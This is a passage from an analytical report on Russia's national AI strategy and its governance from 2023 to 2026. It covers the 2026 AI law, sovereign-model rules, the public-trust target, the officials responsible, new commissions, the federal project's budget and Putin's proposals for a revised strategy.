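CNews reports that most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, while Parlamentskaya Gazeta says the main part takes effect on 1 March 2027. The two outlets probably count different parts as the main one, since in late September Vesti described the law as already in force, and the rules on sovereign and national models start in March.

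The government has yet to make its biggest decision, which is what AI models to allow in sensitive areas. The law lets it require sovereign or national models there, and officials have settled on four areas: education, health care, public administration and critical information infrastructure. Maksut Shadaev, the minister of digital development, wants to make these models compulsory there, with exceptions, according to SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026). Some participants in the government's discussions would allow only sovereign models, while others would let organisations install free open models and train them further. Shadaev expects at least two sovereign models and several national ones to be registered in spring 2027. Organisations that already use other models may keep them until 1 September 2032.

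The aims of safety and security conflict most here. Shadaev acknowledged that large companies point to free open models that sometimes outperform Russian ones. If the better model is foreign, forcing a hospital to use a domestic one could reduce the state's dependence on foreign technology but put patients at greater risk. His ministry's answer is to let organisations run an open foreign model alongside a sovereign one and compare the results. That seems sensible, and it might produce better evidence on safety than the values check if someone publishes the comparisons and hospitals can act on them.

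Two smaller measures may also matter. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, which regulates information security, updated its requirements for protecting personal data in July 2026 to cover the use of AI, CNews reported. The update makes the data-security aim more enforceable. Izvestia's *Промпт перемен* (2026) reported in August that state support for Russian models would come with unified tests. These tests could become the missing standard for trusted AI if they measure errors and misuse as well as general ability.

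### The target for public trust

If public trust in AI rose steadily from 55% in 2022 to the target of 80% in 2030, it would reach about 67% or 68% by the end of 2026.

The available polling suggests that this is ambitious. *Regulatory*, an undated page that appears to come from Russia's national AI portal, cites a finding by the state-owned pollster VCIOM that 32% of Russians don't trust AI technologies. At that level of distrust, at most 68% could trust them. The figure is consistent with the 2022 baseline and would leave about 13% undecided if both came from the same poll. Because the page is undated, the figure doesn't show whether trust has changed since then.

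The indicator refers to trust in "AI technologies" as a whole, but the same person may happily let AI recommend a film and refuse to let it read a medical scan. A pollster could shift the result by several percentage points by mentioning one use and not another, so only repeated surveys with identical wording would be good evidence of a trend.

Even a real rise in trust would be weak evidence of safety. People can judge a translation app by using it, but a patient can't usually tell whether software missed a tumour, and an applicant may never learn that an algorithm caused a refusal. Trust in such systems depends more on reputation, news coverage and official messages. The strategy also aims to make citizens better informed about AI, and an upbeat information campaign could raise the trust indicator even if developers fixed no faults. Frank information about AI's failures might make people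 safer but lower the indicator.

The portal page acknowledges that Russians' fears are "not unfounded", citing deepfakes and other products of generative AI. If so, some of the distrust is justified, and the state should want to remove its causes first. Error rates in certified systems, counts of serious incidents and the share of products that fail certification would better show whether it had done so.

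## The officials and agencies responsible, 2023 to 2026

### Who drafted the revision

In his January 2023 list of instructions, Putin made Anton Vaino, head of the Presidential Administration (the president's staff), and Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin formally responsible for the draft decree. This is weak evidence of who wrote it. Mishustin is responsible for every item on the list that Putin addressed to the government, from subsidies to robotics, so his name mostly shows who was accountable for meeting the deadline.

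The AI Alliance had a smaller role on paper, because the administration and the government only had to involve it. N. V. Maltseva is solely responsible for the tasks that Putin gave to the Alliance and shares responsibility with Mishustin for several other items, including changing rules that hinder AI and ranking universities, but she is not named in the item on the strategy. The Alliance therefore seems to have had a right to be consulted but no duty to deliver the text.

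ANO Digital Economy, Osadchuk's organisation, also took part. A 2019 government resolution gave it a role in managing the national programme of the same name, with the job of finding out what businesses and researchers need. Osadchuk writes that its AI working group, which brings together companies, universities and federal agencies, took an active part in updating the strategy in 2023. According to the organisation's *Итоги деятельности рабочей группы «Искусственный интеллект» АНО ЦЭ в 2023 году* (2023), the group held 29 meetings and 19 expert sessions that year, and its work included assessing measures in national strategic documents.

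That is a fair amount of activity, but the group also had to monitor the federal project, produce analysis and run events. Both accounts come from the organisation, and neither identifies a passage that the group wrote or changed. The claim that the group took part is credible, but how much difference it made is unknown.

### Chernyshenko, Oreshkin, Reshetnikov and Gref

Four other men were prominent in Russian AI policy around the time of the revision, but none of them appears under the drafting instruction.

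Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister, supervised AI research and training. He may well have led the government's side of the drafting, but this is a guess, since he is not on the January 2023 list. His part in carrying out the strategy is much better documented. On 30 May 2024 he chaired a session on fundamental AI research, according to IIS's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024). The participants settled on eleven areas of exploratory research, including new architectures and generative models. Officials also planned to select six centres to do applied research for industrial partners. Chernyshenko later led a session on the research centres at AI Journey, according to HSE University's *HSE’S Achievements in AI Presented at AIJ*.

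There is less evidence on Maxim Oreshkin, the deputy head of the Presidential Administration. He too is missing from the 2023 list. The Administration was the lead drafter, so some involvement is plausible, but his first documented formal responsibility for AI dates from 2026.

Maxim Reshetnikov ran the Ministry of Economic Development, which led AI policy both when Putin ordered the revision and when he signed it. The ministry's staff probably wrote a good part of the government's contribution, but Reshetnikov had only narrower tasks on the list. He was to work with the health and digital ministers to open up anonymised medical data for AI development, and with the tax service to make tax breaks for buyers of Russian technology more effective.

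German Gref is the clearest case of influence without formal responsibility. His one task on the list was to help organise conferences on computing and data transfer, but the list came out of AI Journey, a conference that his bank, Sberbank, hosts. The Kremlin transcript *AI Journey international conference* (2024) shows Gref and Oreshkin accompanying Putin around the exhibition that December. Putin then thanked Sberbank and the AI Alliance, and described how a Sberbank language model was sorting the public's questions for his annual phone-in.

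Access of this kind doesn't show that Gref wrote any of the strategy. The evidence that his bank influenced research policy is stronger. Sberbank and HSE University conducted the forecasting study behind Chernyshenko's May 2024 session, and the study's results were to inform the state's unified AI research programme. The bank helped to shape the state's research priorities while also developing AI, which is a conflict of interest even if its advice was good.

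### The chain of responsibility in the decree

Responsibility for carrying out the strategy is easier to establish. According to mednet.ru, the amended text divides it like this:

- The government carries out the strategy and monitors the results.
- The presidium of the government's digital development commission, a smaller group within that commission, coordinates the work, alongside the planned council on AI safety.
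- The AI Alliance and Digital Economy coordinate business. A committee that reviews the results of agreements between the government and companies also has a part in this.

The text also lists many participants, including local authorities, state academies, universities, funding bodies and state corporations. Having so many makes it hard to hold any one of them accountable for a missed target.

The larger weakness is that the government monitors its own work and writes the annual report to the president. Digital Economy's working group also monitors the federal project, but federal agencies are among its members.

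The presidium approved a "road map" for AI to 2030 on 7 December 2022, but it took a government order to pay for it. In October 2023, the Russian government's *Распоряжение от 5 октября 2023 г. № 2715-р* (2023) released money from the government's reserve fund to carry out the plan, including through a state fund for small enterprises. The presidium's approval came fourteen months before Decree No. 124, which suggests that the decree partly confirmed an existing arrangement.

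### The handovers of 2024

Within ten months of Putin's signature, AI policy had a new lead ministry and a new deputy prime minister.

After a new government was formed in May 2024, Mishustin divided duties among his deputies. Chernyshenko kept AI research and the training of AI specialists, according to Interfax's *Russian PM divides duties between his deputies* (2024). He was to supervise the Ministry of Digital Development only on mass communications and the media, so someone else evidently oversaw the rest of its work.

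Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister who also runs the government's staff, took over AI between May and December 2024, probably in May. By August he was announcing the survey of AI use in organisations. The formal record of his role dates from 18 December, when Mishustin approved changes to the supervision of high-tech fields. Interfax's *Russian Deputy PM Manturov to oversee matters to develop individual high-tech areas* (2024) lists AI among Grigorenko's fields, along with quantum computing, mobile networks and new software. First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov coordinates all the high-tech fields. The December decision updated an earlier division of duties, so Grigorenko may already have been responsible for AI.

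On 1 August 2024, the government's National Center for Artificial Intelligence Development announced that Mishustin had made the Ministry of Digital Development responsible for AI as a high-tech field, DataGuidance reported. The order took effect on 1 September and transferred this responsibility from Reshetnikov's ministry to Maksut Shadaev's.

This reversed a move made in December 2019, when the Ministry of Economic Development took AI over from what Interfax then called the Communications Ministry. Oksana Tarasenko, then a deputy economy minister, explained in Interfax's *Russian Econ Ministry creating artificial intelligence dept* that officials had first seen AI as one digital technology among several, but its growing importance to the economy called for a different ministry. AI had hardly become less important to the economy by 2024, so her argument can't explain the move back. A more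 likely explanation is administrative convenience, as the government was about to put the federal AI project inside a larger digital programme.

After the transfer, state corporations presumably still had to send their own strategies to the Ministry of Economic Development, because a prime minister's order can't amend a presidential decree.

### The commission and subcommittee of 2026

In November 2025, Putin told the government and the Presidential Administration to create a headquarters for the AI industry, the law firm KKMP reported in *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). The government already had an analytical centre, formally under the Ministry of Digital Development, but Putin thought it lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry. He wanted a body that could set tasks, get them done and check the results.

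On 26 February 2026 he created a presidential commission on the development of AI technologies. Its co-chairs are Grigorenko and Oreshkin, so the government and the Kremlin share the lead, much as they shared the drafting in 2023. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) names these other members:

- Defence Minister Andrei Belousov and Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB security service;
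- Reshetnikov, Shadaev and Finance Minister Anton Siluanov;
- Alexey Dyumin, a presidential aide and Putin's former bodyguard;
- Gref and Tigran Khudaverdyan, a former Yandex executive.

Gref gained a formal role in AI policy three years after the order to revise the strategy. Meduza doesn't name Chernyshenko as a member, though its list may be incomplete.

On 6 March, Mishustin approved the membership of the government's own subcommittee on developing and introducing AI. Grigorenko leads it alone. Its members include the ministers for industry, education, agriculture, health, science and energy, as well as Reshetnikov and Shadaev, according to KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026). The defence ministry and the FSB also have representatives on it.

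Regional commissions form the third tier. Putin ordered regional leaders to set them up by 1 June 2026. The table shows how the three tiers divide the work, with the president above them.

| Level | Leader | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| President | Vladimir Putin | Sets the overall goals and signs any decree amending the strategy |
| Presidential commission | Grigorenko and Oreshkin | Coordinates federal agencies, the central bank and the regions; develops measures on models, computing, electronic components and power supply; analyses risks and threats |
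| Government subcommittee | Grigorenko | Chooses priority areas for adoption; develops criteria for Russian models; plans data centres and state support |
| Regional commissions | Heads of the regions | Coordinate local adoption and send proposals to the federal level |

If a region wanted a large AI data centre, its commission would send the proposal to Moscow, where the subcommittee would fit it into the plans for data centres and state support. If the power grid couldn't supply the centre, the presidential commission could take up the problem, since its remit includes electricity for AI, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. Any federal money would still need a government decision, as it did in 2023.

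None of these bodies makes law. The 2026 AI law went through the Ministry of Digital Development and then through the government and parliament. The ministry's public consultation on the draft closed on 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development closes consultation on draft Law* (2026).

This system may not give Putin the headquarters he asked for. The commission's stated tasks are mostly to coordinate and to develop measures, which is weaker than giving orders and checking results. Its members' rank may matter more than its legal powers, since a ministry is unlikely to ignore a body that includes the finance minister and the head of the FSB. Grigorenko's position at the top of both federal bodies should also keep them from conflicting, but it means that he helps supervise his own work.

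The split between the two bodies also affects how much influence business has. The subcommittee develops the criteria for Russian models, and all the members KKMP names are officials. Sberbank has a large commercial interest in those criteria, but Gref formally has a say only at the level above, though his views probably reach the subcommittee.

### The federal project and its budget

Much of the state's AI money goes through the federal project "Artificial Intelligence". The government approved it only in 2021, well after Putin's deadline, according to *National strategy*, a page on Russia's national AI portal. The page gives the project's funding as 24.1 billion roubles from the state budget and 5.1 billion from other sources. It lists Grigorenko as the project's curator, the senior official who oversees it, and Grigory Borisenko as its manager. The page advertises an October 2024 forum,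 so these officials probably held their posts around then, but the budget is for the project as approved in 2021.

If the 24.1 billion roubles covers 2021 to 2024, it averages about 6 billion a year. Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI* (2023) reports that Mishustin announced 5.2 billion for 2024 in September 2023, a little below that average. The difference isn't good evidence of a cut, because spending can easily vary from year to year and the two figures may not cover the same things. Outside money makes up only about a sixth of the project's total, so most of what Russian companies spend on AI must lie outside the project and beyond its manager's direct control.

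Werner's *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (2024) reported that Decree No. 124 set a deadline of 1 July 2024 for making AI development part of a larger national project. That project, "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State", began in 2025, and its AI component runs to 2030. Kesarev's *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025), a consultancy note, describes the component and its performance indicators as built around "catch-up development", with particular emphasis on training people and gradually introducing AI into public administration and industry.

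If that is right, officials could meet the project's indicators without coming close to the strategy's goal of world leadership. Kesarev gives no budget for the new period, and the portal's figure covers the previous one, so neither shows whether the government has raised or cut the project's funding since 2025.

### After the April 2026 meeting

On 10 April 2026 Putin met officials and the heads of leading Russian technology companies at the Kremlin. They discussed speeding up AI adoption and building a stable domestic technological base, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). The news report *Putin orders major AI project* (2026) adds that he told the government to draw up a national plan for deploying AI. He also called for changes to education, an assessment of the risks, progress in defence, and the promotion of Russian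 AI abroad.

Putin had already asked the government and regional leaders for a national plan on generative AI in November 2025. He also wanted every agency to provide, by March 2026, full information on its use of AI. The April order seems to have widened the plan from generative AI to AI in general.

On 24 June, a speaker at a meeting of the State Council's commission on the data economy, quoted by IIS (2026), described a move that year to the "systematic implementation" of AI in key sectors, with performance targets. Parliament passed the AI law in July, but the plan itself still seems to have been unapproved in late November.

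Putin's speech at AI Journey on 26 November suggests that the national action plan was still awaiting approval a year after he first asked for one. Kommersant reported that he proposed to "adjust" the plan, which would imply that one already existed. However, *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года* (Балакирев, 2026) quotes him directly as proposing to "approve" it. The quotation is better evidence than the paraphrase, and the Chinese state agency Xinhua also understood him to mean approval.

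The 2036 end date in his speech was also ambiguous. He was probably describing the next version of the strategy. It seems unlikely that the current one had already been extended, because Kommersant's account of the strategy that day mentions only the 2019 text, which runs to 2030, and the 2024 update.

The speech gives some idea of what that version might contain. As 栾 (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, reported for Xinhua, Putin had four requests concerning Russian models:

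- digitising large amounts of reliable data to train them;
- a settings page in every mobile operating system used in Russia, where people can choose an AI model or agent, including a Russian one;
- conditions that speed up the spread of Russian models and so make it easier to invest in them;
- wider use of AI in scientific research and national technology projects.

He also proposed partnerships between the state and private investors to build data centres and connect them to the grid quickly. He wanted rules on what AI agents may not do without human control and participation. These rules, which remain a proposal, would address the problem of systems exceeding their limits more directly than anything in the digest of the 2024 text.

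In early December 2026, the strategy in force was still the 2019 document as amended by Decree No. 124. Chernyshenko's statement that the government would update the strategy suggests that it may lead the drafting this time, whereas the 2023 order put the Presidential Administration first. Putin signed the previous revision a little over a year after ordering it. He signed it 83 days after promising it at AI Journey, but the drafters had already been at work for months when he made that promise. Unless a draft is similarly far along now, a new strategy is unlikely before the spring of 2027.
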